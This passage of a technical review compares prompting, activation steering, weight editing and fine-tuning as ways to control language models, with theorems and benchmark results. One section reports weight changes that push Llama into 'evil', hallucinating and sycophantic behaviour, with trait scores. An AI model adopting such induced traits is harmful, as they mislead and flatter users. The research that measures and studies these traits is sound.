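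Goldwaser and colleagues call the conditions for such a rewrite "input controllability" and "output controllability". These terms describe whether changes to a block's weights can compensate for changes in the vectors that enter and bypass it. This sense of "controllability" is separate from a user's ability to get the model to write formally, for example.

### A reusable version of the prompt

A weight change that lasts for one token is of little practical use. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for a single change that works for many. They run a model on example texts with and without an instruction and record $a_i$ and $\delta_i$ for each token $i$. They then compute a "thought vector", which is the average shift, and a "thought matrix", which minimises the total squared error:

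$$\bar\delta = \frac1n \sum_i \delta_i, \qquad \Delta W = \Big(\sum_i W\delta_i\, a_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

For the two tokens above, the average shift is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is wrong for both. The matrix, with 0.5 in its top right and bottom left corners, gives each token exactly the right shift. But if a third token has $a = (2,2)$ and the prompt would not have shifted it, the matrix still shifts it by $(1,1)$.

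Mazzawi and colleagues see the first formula as a justification for building steering vectors from averages. It is one, in the sense that the average is the best single shift when a single shift is all one may use. They then applied such changes to Gemma 3 1B, removed the instruction and measured accuracy:

| Task | Original model with the prompt | Changed model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
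| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented entries | 100% | 91% |

Ten examples were enough for the arithmetic tasks. The paper describes the translation and capitals results together as highly comparable to prompting, which is fair for translation but not for capitals.

Accuracy on the invented entries also fell considerably when the question used a different template from the one used to calculate the change. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and the third token in the example shows how that can happen. The least-squares formula controls the shift only for activations like those in its examples. By the standards of weight editing, these changes have good reliability but poor generality.

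### Turning steering vectors into edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from a steering vector $v$ and use it to decide which weights to change. Their method treats each attention head and each neuron in the feed-forward blocks as a separate component with its own weights $W$, and gives it a rank-one edit:

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,u\,k^\top, \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad k = \frac{W^\top v}{\lVert W^\top v \rVert}$$

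The edit can change the component's output only along $v$, by an amount that depends on $k \cdot h$. Because $k \cdot h$ is proportional to $v \cdot Wh$, the component's existing contribution in that direction, the edit scales that contribution up or down.

The strength $\lambda$ depends on the cosine $g$ between $v$ and the component's average output. A threshold sets $\lambda$ to zero for components weakly connected to the behaviour. For example, with a threshold of 0.2 and a divisor of 0.3, a component with $g = 0.05$ gets no edit, one with $g = 0.5$ gets $\lambda = (0.5 - 0.2)/0.3 = 1$, and one with $g = -0.35$ gets $\lambda = -0.5$, which weakens it.

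The resulting edit has a different effect from the steering it came from. When $W$ is the identity, $v$ is $(2,0)$ and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the edit is the weight change in the table of shifts above. It matches steering on one input, has no effect on another and shifts the third in the opposite direction.

Sun and colleagues regard this selectivity as an advantage. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, their edits outperformed the best of three steering methods by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening a model's reasoning. They chose three settings for the edits by a search on held-out data, whereas they produced the steering results by varying the strength, so some of the gain may reflect more tuning. The safety and truthfulness edits were mostly in a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over neurons in many layers.

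### Priors and evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, look for unity in the outputs. They treat a model as if it were estimating which of two concepts applies, say a certain persona $c$ or its absence $c'$. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a text $x$ are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better $c$ explains the text. In logarithms, this becomes a sum:

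$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

Worked examples in the prompt add to the last term, the evidence. Steering adds a constant whatever the text is, so it acts like a change in the prior odds. With $N$ examples and steering strength $m$, the proposed formula for the log odds is

$$a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the starting point and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. Suppose $a = 2$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. With 16 examples and no steering, the log odds are $-6 + 4 = -2$, and the persona's answer has a probability of 12%. Steering with $m = 1$ raises this to 50%, and $m = 2$ raises it to 88%. The persona's answer becomes the more likely one after 36 examples without steering, but after only 16 with $m = 1$ and 4 with $m = 2$. In this sense, steering can replace examples,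 and the formula gives the exchange rate.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five personas and up to 128 examples. The model answered yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers on some steering strengths and predicted the model's average answers at others. These predictions had a 0.98 correlation with the actual probabilities. They also predicted how many examples it would take to switch the answer, with a correlation of 0.97.

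This is the best evidence that steering and examples are interchangeable, but it concerns averages. Tan and colleagues found that the same vector can make the desired answer more likely on some questions and less likely on others, which a constant shift in the log odds can't produce. Both findings can be true, since averaging over a dataset hides differences between questions. The account also covers only two-sided concepts and one way of building vectors. It fails at high steering strengths, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect to predict.

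### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* whether any prompt could put a model into the internal state that steering produces. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space. Here the function maps each prompt to the activations the model computes from it.

Let $\tilde r_i$ be the steered activation at position $i$ of one prompt, and let $r'_k$ be the ordinary activation at position $k$ of another. For a difference-of-means vector, their main theorem states that

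$$P_\Theta(\tilde r_i = r'_k) = 0$$

The probability is over the model's weights $\Theta$, which start out as random numbers. The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of these weights. If the model is built from real-analytic functions (smooth functions that equal their Taylor series near every point), this distance is also real-analytic. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. A single choice of weights with a non-zero distance rules out the first possibility, and Mishra and colleagues construct one for each case.

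The theorem assumes that the random starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that training takes a finite number of steps. Each group of prompts used to compute the steering vector must contain at least two prompts, and at least one prompt must differ in length from one in the opposite group. No position may hold the same token in every prompt of a group. Mishra and colleagues say that all practical datasets meet these conditions, but prompts formatted for chat normally begin with the same marker, which violates the last condition. The proof seems to need only a weaker condition, so the problem is probably in the wording.

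One proof shows that a steering vector drawn at random almost surely produces activations that no prompt produces. A related proof shows that even if someone chooses the vector so that the activations match a prompt's at one position, they almost surely differ at the next.

### How much the theorem rules out

A prompt is unlikely to reproduce the effect of activation steering exactly. Prompts are finite strings of tokens from a finite list, so they are countable, and their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Suppose a model has only three prompts, whose activations are the numbers 0, 1 and 2.5. Steering shifts an activation, and a shift moves one of these points to another only if it is exactly 1, 1.5 or 2.5 in either direction. Almost all shifts have other sizes and produce activations that match no prompt.

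The same reasoning applies to shifts of any size. Even a steering vector scaled down to a billionth of its length produces a state that no prompt can, although the model's replies would almost certainly stay the same. The theorem therefore doesn't show that prompts can't reproduce steered behaviour. Showing that would require knowing how close prompts can get to the steered state and how close they need to get to produce the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave matching within a tolerance for future work. They also leave open what happens when a computer rounds activations to a limited set of values, although a test with heavily rounded weights gave similar results. The theorem doesn't cover soft prompts, because their vectors can vary continuously.

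The distance measurements covered three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, two steering vectors and ten prompts for each vector. A search program called SipIt tried every token in the model's vocabulary at each position and compared the resulting activation with a given one. It recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations, but found no match for steered activations in any model, even at the first token.

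Some of this is true by construction at the first token, where the steered activation is the ordinary one plus the steering vector, so its distance from the original token's activation is the length of that vector. Other tokens usually came no closer, which the construction doesn't guarantee. The nearest tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt again, which suggests that steering doesn't move a model towards the state that some different prompt would produce.

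SipIt is limited to prompts of the same length, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer ones with up to 64 examples of steered replies. In Llama-3.2-1B, the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, even where the model's behaviour came to resemble that of the steered model. In the other models, the distance grew fairly little. Mishra and colleagues take this as a reply to the Bayesian account, but it contradicts only a claim that Bigelow and colleagues didn't test, because the effects of steering and examples can add up in the output probabilities even when the activations behind them differ.

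### How unevenly a prompt acts

Ordinary steering differs from prompting partly because it treats all tokens alike. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model write a reply under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and then computed the activations for the same reply with and without the instruction. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

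They then trained a kind of steering that imitates this pattern. It still moves activations along one direction $z$ at each layer, but a small function of the activation sets the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\ w \cdot h + \beta)\,z$$

Training adjusts $w$, $\beta$ and $z$ to bring the steered activations close to the prompted ones. With $w = (1,0)$ and $\beta = -1$, the three inputs in the table of shifts would get steering strengths of 1, 0 and 0. The effect of this steering depends on the input, as the effect of a weight change does.

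Heyman and Vandeputte measure how well steering imitates a prompt by dividing the size of the error by the size of the prompt's effect. A score of 0 means a perfect copy, and a score of 1 means the result is no better than no steering. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer, so it left the activations less like the prompted ones than no steering would have. The score dropped below 1 in later layers.

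The version that imitates the prompt at every layer did far better. From layer 10 onwards, its activations were closer to the prompted activations than those from other prompts with the same meaning were. This is a sensible standard for closeness, since few people would call two wordings of the same request different mechanisms. The result shows that steering can come close to a prompt, but Mishra and colleagues ask whether a prompt can match steering.

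The imitation also carried over to behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B expressed three personality traits with an average score of 96.4 out of 100 when steered by the imitation, compared with 95.7 when prompted and 30.2 when steered by a difference-of-means vector at one layer, all at the same level of coherence. The imitation was less successful with formatting instructions, of which Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% when prompted and 71.3% when steered. For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the error, which suggests that a single direction can't capture what the prompt does. Some of these instructions also contain details such as the number of sections, and one fixed vector for "write in sections" can't specify two sections in one case and three in another.

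### An exact match at one attention head

*One Token Can Be Enough* contains a more exact result about a much smaller part of the model. It asks when steering an existing token can have the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt. (A head is one of the parallel copies of the attention calculation in a block.)

Suppose an existing token has attention weight $a_t$ and value $v_t$, and the added prompt token would have weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$. One steered token can replace both if it has

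$$a_s = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_s = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

In the earlier Lyon example, the question had the value −2 and 60% of the attention, and the prompt had the value +5 and 40%. A single token with the value 0.8 and all of the attention gives the same result.

The steering vector has to set the token's attention weight and value separately. The theorem shows that a suitable vector always exists if some direction changes the dot product of the token's key with the current query without changing the token's value. It also assumes that all other activations stay fixed.

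However, the vector is made for one query. If a later token divides its attention evenly between the question and the prompt, the prompted result is $0.5 \times (-2) + 0.5 \times 5 = 1.5$, while the steered token still gives 0.8. The results match only for queries that differ from the original in certain directions. For any other query, the error is at most proportional to its distance from the set of matching queries. Measurements on OLMo 3 7B were consistent with this. The errors also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens to imitate and the number of tokens steered. Extending the match to every layer of a model is an open problem.

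The theorem led to an experiment called Prefix Steering, which, like a prompt, intervenes only at the start. It adds an ordinary steering vector at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at the next few tokens, then stops. Across five tasks and four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, with less damage to general abilities. On maths problems, this brief steering still influenced how the model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning.

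The effect of steering could last in two ways. Later tokens can attend to the altered activations, or the steered model may write a different opening, which then influences the rest of the reply as ordinary text. In one example, a model steered at a single token began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse the request. If the opening words account for most of the effect, supplying them as text should change the reply in much the same way as steering. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

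### What is matched, and for which inputs

The results for and against unity are compatible, because they compare different things:

| Source | What is matched | For which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The form of the equation and the shape of the curves | All, but the shifts themselves differ |
| Dherin and colleagues; Goldwaser and colleagues | The output of a block or of the whole model, exactly in theory | One token in one text |
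| Mazzawi and colleagues | Correct answers, to varying degrees | Inputs similar to the examples used |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Average output probabilities | A set of questions about one concept |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | Activations, approximately | New replies that express the same trait |
| *One Token Can Be Enough* | The output of one attention head, exactly | One query and some related ones |
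| Mishra and colleagues | Internal states, with no exact match | Any prompt |

*Steer2Edit* is not in the table because it uses information from a steering vector to build a different intervention, rather than trying to match an existing one.

Whether one mechanism can exactly reproduce another depends mostly on how many numbers it has that can be set to any value. A weight matrix has millions, so changing it can always reproduce a prompt's effect on one token, and on several tokens if enough entries are free to change. A steering vector has thousands. A prompt has none, because its tokens come from a fixed list. This is why a prompt can be converted exactly into a weight change, but a steering vector can't be converted exactly into a prompt. The difference has little to do with how any of these mechanisms affects behaviour.

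Anyone replacing one mechanism with another needs the replacement to work on a wide range of inputs more than they need it to be exact. A company that uses a prompt to get formal replies could replace it with a weight change that is slightly off on every customer's question, but not with one that is perfect for one token and useless for the next. Of the conversions in the table, only those of Mazzawi and colleagues and of Heyman and Vandeputte produce a replacement the company could use on new questions, and both are approximate.

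Whether an ordinary prompt can lead the model to the same string of tokens as steering is a question about the reachable set, and comparing activations can't answer it. In a small test by Mishra and colleagues, an automatic prompt optimiser failed to find a prompt that reproduced the steered replies, but as with Bhargava and colleagues' searches, this doesn't show that no such prompt exists. Mishra and colleagues also put a steered reply into the prompt and told Llama-3.2-1B to copy it. The model did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. The same text can therefore come from different internal states, although copying is a trivial way to reach an output and wouldn't help with a new question.

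## Experiments that compare the mechanisms on the same task

To find out which mechanism works best, researchers give several mechanisms the same targets and score the results in the same way. Ashok and Póczos (2024) compared prompting an instruction-tuned model with older methods that reweight token scores, and prompting usually did better. The main exception was controlling the number of sentences. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote exactly two sentences 92% of the time when prompted and 100% of the time with NeuroLogic, which tries out a continuation for each candidate token and checks it against the constraint. But when the text had to be one to five words long, prompting succeeded 72% of the time and NeuroLogic 5%.

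Later comparisons include activation steering and fine-tuning, and prompting usually performs best in these too. The size of its lead, and sometimes whether it leads at all, depends on the target and the measure.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a method could make a model bring up a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while answering an unrelated request. The 500 concepts came from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that expressed it, and the model under test wrote 72 ordinary ones. Steering methods could learn from both groups, while fine-tuning used only the responses that expressed the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to mention the concept, and this instruction preceded the user's request.

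The model then answered ten requests per concept. For steering, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five of the requests and reported the results on the other five. Another language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept ($C$), for relevance to the request ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

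It is zero if any of the three is zero. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing. These are the average scores for the two Gemma-2 models, which have 2 and 9 billion parameters:

| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Activations (trained) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.68 | not tested |
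| LoRA | Some weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations (trained) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | Activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Every nonzero score is at least 1, so an average of 0.24 means that at most 24% of the replies steered with a difference of means passed on all three counts. For prompting on the larger model, more than half must have passed.

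Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning and conclude that fine-tuning comes second. But LoReFT trains a change to the activations, and Yang and colleagues class it as activation steering. By that classification, steering takes second place and ties with prompting on the smaller model. The gap between LoReFT and a difference of means is much larger than the gap between LoReFT and LoRA, so "steering" is too broad a category for a single verdict. (The result for full fine-tuning is also less certain than the others, because it covers only 20 concepts.)

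The benchmark also measures how well each method detects a concept in existing text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, scored 0.94, among the best. Yet steering along the probe's direction hardly worked, so a direction that detects a concept well can be nearly useless for controlling it.

AxBench has two limitations. The first is that its judge's scores match people's only about as closely as people's scores match each other, which isn't very closely. Five people rated 30 replies each, and their scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the judge's and 0.57 with each other's. The second is that the prompting score measures the combined effect of the prompt and earlier instruction tuning.

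### Better features for sparse autoencoders

The poor result for sparse autoencoders led to at least two replies. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes it to the choice of features, because many features become active when a concept appears in the input but have little effect on what the model writes. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the score on Gemma-2-9B. Even three times the original 0.17 would be only about half of prompting's 1.07.

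In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attributed the weak steering results of sparse autoencoders to the way their features had been labelled. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They labelled features with these tags by checking which features were active in which posts, and kept the best 50 matches that passed their filters. With these labels, steering scored about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, but lower than prompting. The paper's full title overstates these results by saying that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines".

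Even the tie with LoRA is uncertain, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from Wu and colleagues, who had used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, perhaps because the new ones are simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also started from features that work and looked for labels to describe them, whereas a user starts with a target. A company that wants formal replies, for example, needs a feature for formality, and there may not be a good one. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model and see its main use in research.

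### Broad targets and exact wording

The labels in AxBench often describe particular words or tokens, because automatic labelling tends to miss more abstract patterns. This may put steering at a disadvantage. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tests the effect of detail directly with a benchmark called SteerEval. It has 72 targets in three domains (personality, sentiment and language features), divided evenly among three levels of detail. From broadest to most specific, the targets might be enthusiasm, celebratory emphasis and the word "hooray".

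Each target comes with 70 training questions and 30 test questions, and each question has one answer that fits the target and one that doesn't. The scoring resembles AxBench's, but each of the three scores runs from 0 to 4. RePS, the strongest steering method tested, trains a vector on the pairs of answers. These are the averages for Gemma-2-9B, calculated from the paper's detailed results (its text gives somewhat lower figures for steering):

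| Method | Broad target | Manner of expression | Exact wording | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |

Steering with a difference of means works as well as prompting on broad targets, but when the target is exact wording, it works no better than not steering at all. How it compares with prompting therefore depends on which kinds of target a benchmark includes, and its overall mean of 1.98 doesn't represent either kind.

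The results were similar on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the best steering method again matched a plain prompt on broad targets. With three examples added, prompting beat steering even on these targets, scoring 3.08 against 2.79 on Qwen and 3.33 against 2.87 on Llama. More examples helped little beyond that, and they sometimes made the results worse when the target was exact wording.

Increasing the steering strength didn't fix the poor results on exact wording, so the vectors probably lack the necessary information. A word like "hooray" may appear only once in a long reply, so it contributes little to an average over many activations. Training the vector, as in RePS, helps, but even RePS scored only about 1.0 at this level on Qwen and Llama. Steering might therefore be reasonable for making replies more formal, but it would be a poor way to make each one open with "Dear customer".

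### Counting more side effects

AxBench and SteerEval check only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, SteerScope, compares 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models using 15 measures, 11 of them for side effects. Besides relevance and fluency, the 11 cover knowledge, language understanding, maths, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

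Some of the results can be compared directly with AxBench because they use the same three scores. The table shows changes from the unmodified Gemma-2-9B on English requests. For methods with adjustable strength, Yang and colleagues used the setting with the best overall score.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
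| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

The best method depends on the measure. The fixed prompt, which tells the model to mention the concept even if the answer makes no sense, produces the strongest expression of the concept. The prompt written by a language model harms relevance least. A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating steering that acts at every layer, has the best overall score. Heyman and Vandeputte likewise found that prompt-imitating steering compares well with prompting on AxBench.

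LoRA and full fine-tuning do worse than the prompt written by a language model in every column. On Gemma-2-2B, they expressed the concept more strongly than that prompt (1.08 and 1.17, against 0.96) but lost more relevance (0.30 and 0.68, against 0.11). The figures for full fine-tuning are again the least certain because they cover only 13 to 15 concepts, against 50 for the other methods.

To summarise all eleven side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each change by the range of its scale and take the average:

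$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11} \sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j(\alpha)$ is the score on measure $j$ at strength $\alpha$, and $s_j$ is the range of that measure's scale. The difference changes sign for measures where lower is better. If a method lowered maths accuracy by 10 percentage points and changed nothing else, $D$ would be about 0.009.

For A-PSR on Gemma-2-9B, $D$ was 0.12. The losses of relevance and fluency in the table, divided by the scores' range of 2, are only 0.10 and 0.05. If these losses are typical of all the concepts, the other nine measures must have worsened by about 0.13 on average. AxBench therefore doesn't measure most of the damage, which explains how A-PSR can win there and still have a worse trade-off.

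By this broader measure, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt written by a language model also caused more side effects, on both models. Giving all eleven measures equal weight is an arbitrary choice, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8% of them, no other method beat that prompt on both concept and side effects. The share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one when the random weights were usually concentrated on a few measures. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might have good reason to prefer another method.

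A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than the prompt does, so the prompt doesn't beat it on both counts, and this result doesn't show that prompting is best. The better choice depends on how strongly someone wants the concept expressed and what they would give up for it.

When Yang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B with non-English requests, the prompt written by a language model kept 95% of its overall gain, compared with 96% for A-PSR, 94% for LoRA, 83% for full fine-tuning and 61% for ReFT-r1. Prompting's advantage over some trained steering methods is larger for users who write in languages other than English.

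### Strength and the value of a dial

A-PSR can outperform a prompt it learned to imitate because its strength is adjustable. Yang and colleagues trained it on the effects of prompts written by a language model, and it scored best overall on Gemma-2-9B at 2.5 times the trained strength. A user can adjust a prompt's effect only by rewording it, though that may change the effect a lot, since the two prompts in the table differ by 0.37 points in concept expression.

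A method with an adjustable strength also requires someone to choose that strength. Wu and colleagues chose one for each concept with the help of their judge. A company could do the same only if it had suitable test requests and a way to score the replies. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method for the results in the table, and they note that these results may be somewhat optimistic because they used the same data to choose the strength and to evaluate the method. A prompt doesn't need this step, although a company would be wise to test its wording too.

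In AxBench, relevance fell as steering strength rose for every steering method, and at the earlier layers the concept score rose and then fell. In SteerScope, however, very weak steering sometimes slightly improved performance on unrelated tests. Some of these gains on the knowledge test MMLU vanished or turned into losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of the vector, so they probably depend on the concept rather than on small disturbances in general.

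Weak steering can also supplement a prompt. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) compared steering vectors for occupational roles with system prompts that assign the same roles. On Llama, the success rate was 19 to 20 percentage points higher with prompting than with steering. But adding a weak vector to the prompt raised the success rate by 5.0 to 7.8 points over the prompt alone in all five settings where the text stayed coherent enough. Most comparisons rank prompting against steering, which doesn't show how well the two work together.

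The same experiments show that sampling temperature can change the effect of steering. Steering without a role prompt raised Llama's success rate by 7.0 points at a temperature of zero but had no clear effect at 0.5 or 1.0. A benchmark run at only one temperature could miss this difference.

### Tasks other than mentioning a concept

Prompting may not outperform steering on every kind of task. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) presents a steering method that trails prompting on AxBench but beats it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, on all three models tested. One possible explanation for the truthfulness result is that an instruction to be truthful, unlike one to mention baseball, doesn't specify what to write, so the model still has to work out which answers are true.

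*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares steering with fine-tuning on judging whether arguments are logical, regardless of whether their content is believable. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering scored 95.0 in English and fine-tuning 98.6, on a measure that combines accuracy with a penalty for being swayed by content. Steering was slightly ahead in other languages with plenty of training text (85.4 against 84.6) and behind in languages with little (65.3 against 70.1). Steering also sharply reduced accuracy on tests of factual knowledge, which is a plausible side effect of teaching a model to ignore content and a serious problem for most uses.

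### Comparisons that include weight changes

Most studies compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and only a few include fine-tuning, as *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out. Even fewer seem to include small, targeted weight changes.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, tested such changes on three unwelcome traits. Their method, TFTV, turns a normalised steering vector $\bar s$ into a rank-one change to a weight matrix:

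$$\Delta W = \alpha\, \bar s\, k^\top$$

They construct $k$ so that a typical input pushes the output in the direction of $\bar s$, and so that at $\alpha = 1$ the change is as large as the original matrix. They compared TFTV with ordinary steering, with Steer2Edit and with task vectors, which are the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original ones. For each method, they reported the setting that produced the strongest trait while keeping the text reasonably coherent. These are the trait scores for Llama-3.1-8B, out of 100:

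| Trait | No change | Steering | Steer2Edit | TFTV | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0 | 14 | 27 | 63 | 96 |
| Hallucination | 17 | 62 | 89 | 99 | 95 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 64 | 81 | 95 | 90 |

Weight changes did better than steering on all three traits (evil, hallucination and sycophancy). The methods differed more in their side effects. The task vector for evil lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 77% to 60%, while TFTV left it at 76%. On Qwen2.5-7B, TFTV also scored higher than steering on evil and hallucination, but steering was slightly ahead on sycophancy (90.5 against 89.8).

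The main results leave out prompting, so they don't show whether a system prompt would have worked as well. The rule for choosing settings also favors methods that can push a trait very far, so the results would be of little use to a company that wanted slightly more formal replies.

For single facts, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, did compare weight editing, fine-tuning, prompting and steering. They made 120 separate edits from CounterFact. Their own method, MEGA, steers activations over a range of layers and, like the earlier steering method SAKE, has a detector that switches it on only when a prompt concerns the edited fact. Besides the usual measures, they used two tests with prompts that cast doubt on the new fact. On Llama-2-7B, the success rates were:

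| Method | Edited fact | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts preserved | First doubt test | Second doubt test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 45% | 43% | 44% | 1% | 66% |
| ROME | 100% | 81% | 91% | 3% | 41% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 83% | 94% | 12% | 54% |
| Prompting (IKE) | 100% | 89% | 34% | 0% | 5% |
| Steering (MEGA) | 99% | 91% | 89% | 100% | 97% |

MEGA averages 95% across all five columns, and MEMIT, the best weight editor, averages 69%. On the first three columns alone, MEGA averages 93% and MEMIT 92%. MEGA's large overall lead comes almost entirely from the doubt tests, so it matters only to someone who expects users to argue with the model.

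The ranking changed again on a second dataset, which tests consequences of the edits and refers to the subject by other names. On Llama-2-7B, ROME had the best average, at 50% against MEGA's 42%. On GPT-2 XL, MEGA led, 50% to 40%. Cao and colleagues also report MEGA's results for the best range of layers on each dataset and model, which may overstate its performance.

Still, weight editing was not clearly better than steering even at changing individual facts, the task researchers designed it for. The practical advantage of weight editing is that the change stays in the weights. Some of MEGA's success at preserving unrelated facts comes from its detector. IKE had no comparable filter in this test, and SCR showed how much such a filter can help prompting.

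### Larger models

AxBench, SteerEval, SteerScope and the two studies of weight changes all used models of at most 14 billion parameters, and there seems to be no comparable test on much larger ones. AxBench and SteerScope differ on whether prompting's advantage over other methods grows with model size. In AxBench, prompting's score rose from 0.71 with the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 with the 9-billion-parameter one, while LoReFT's rose only from 0.71 to 0.77 and ReFT-r1's fell slightly. In SteerScope, the best steering method, A-PSR, improved about as much as the prompt written by a language model, with overall gains rising from 0.95 to 1.18 for A-PSR and from 0.84 to 1.03 for the prompt. Two sizes from one family of models are too little evidence to tell which pattern would continue.

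## What a claim of control has to specify

AxBench and the benchmarks that followed it rank prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuned models as alternative methods for the same task. Researchers disagree about whether such a ranking makes sense, mostly because they disagree about how finely to distinguish between kinds of control.

### How finely to distinguish

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) takes the broadest view. It defines adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements, and treats whether the method changes weights, inputs or activations as secondary. The best argument for this view is that a company that wants formal replies cares about the replies and the cost of getting them, not about which numbers inside the model change.

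Ostermann and colleagues compare methods on eight criteria. A plus means published work commonly demonstrates the property, and a minus means it regularly reports a limitation or drawback. A zero means the evidence is mixed or thin, or the answer depends heavily on the task.

| Criterion | What it asks | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Difference of means | Trained steering | Sparse-autoencoder steering |
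|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Is the behaviour stable across trials and similar inputs? | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation | Does the change carry over to new settings? | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | Does other behaviour stay the same? | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | Does it need little computation? | + | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | Does it work with little data? | + | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
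| Composability | Can one combine several changes? | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | Is it easy to apply and evaluate? | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | Can one undo it? | + | − | + | + | + | + |

The ratings don't cover weight editing. They summarise other people's papers, and Ostermann and colleagues call them "indicative rather than definitive", which seems right. For example, difference-of-means vectors get a plus for specificity, mainly because they reduce accuracy on MMLU only slightly, while prompting gets a zero. But in Yang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-9B, such vectors reduced relevance far more than a prompt written by a language model did.

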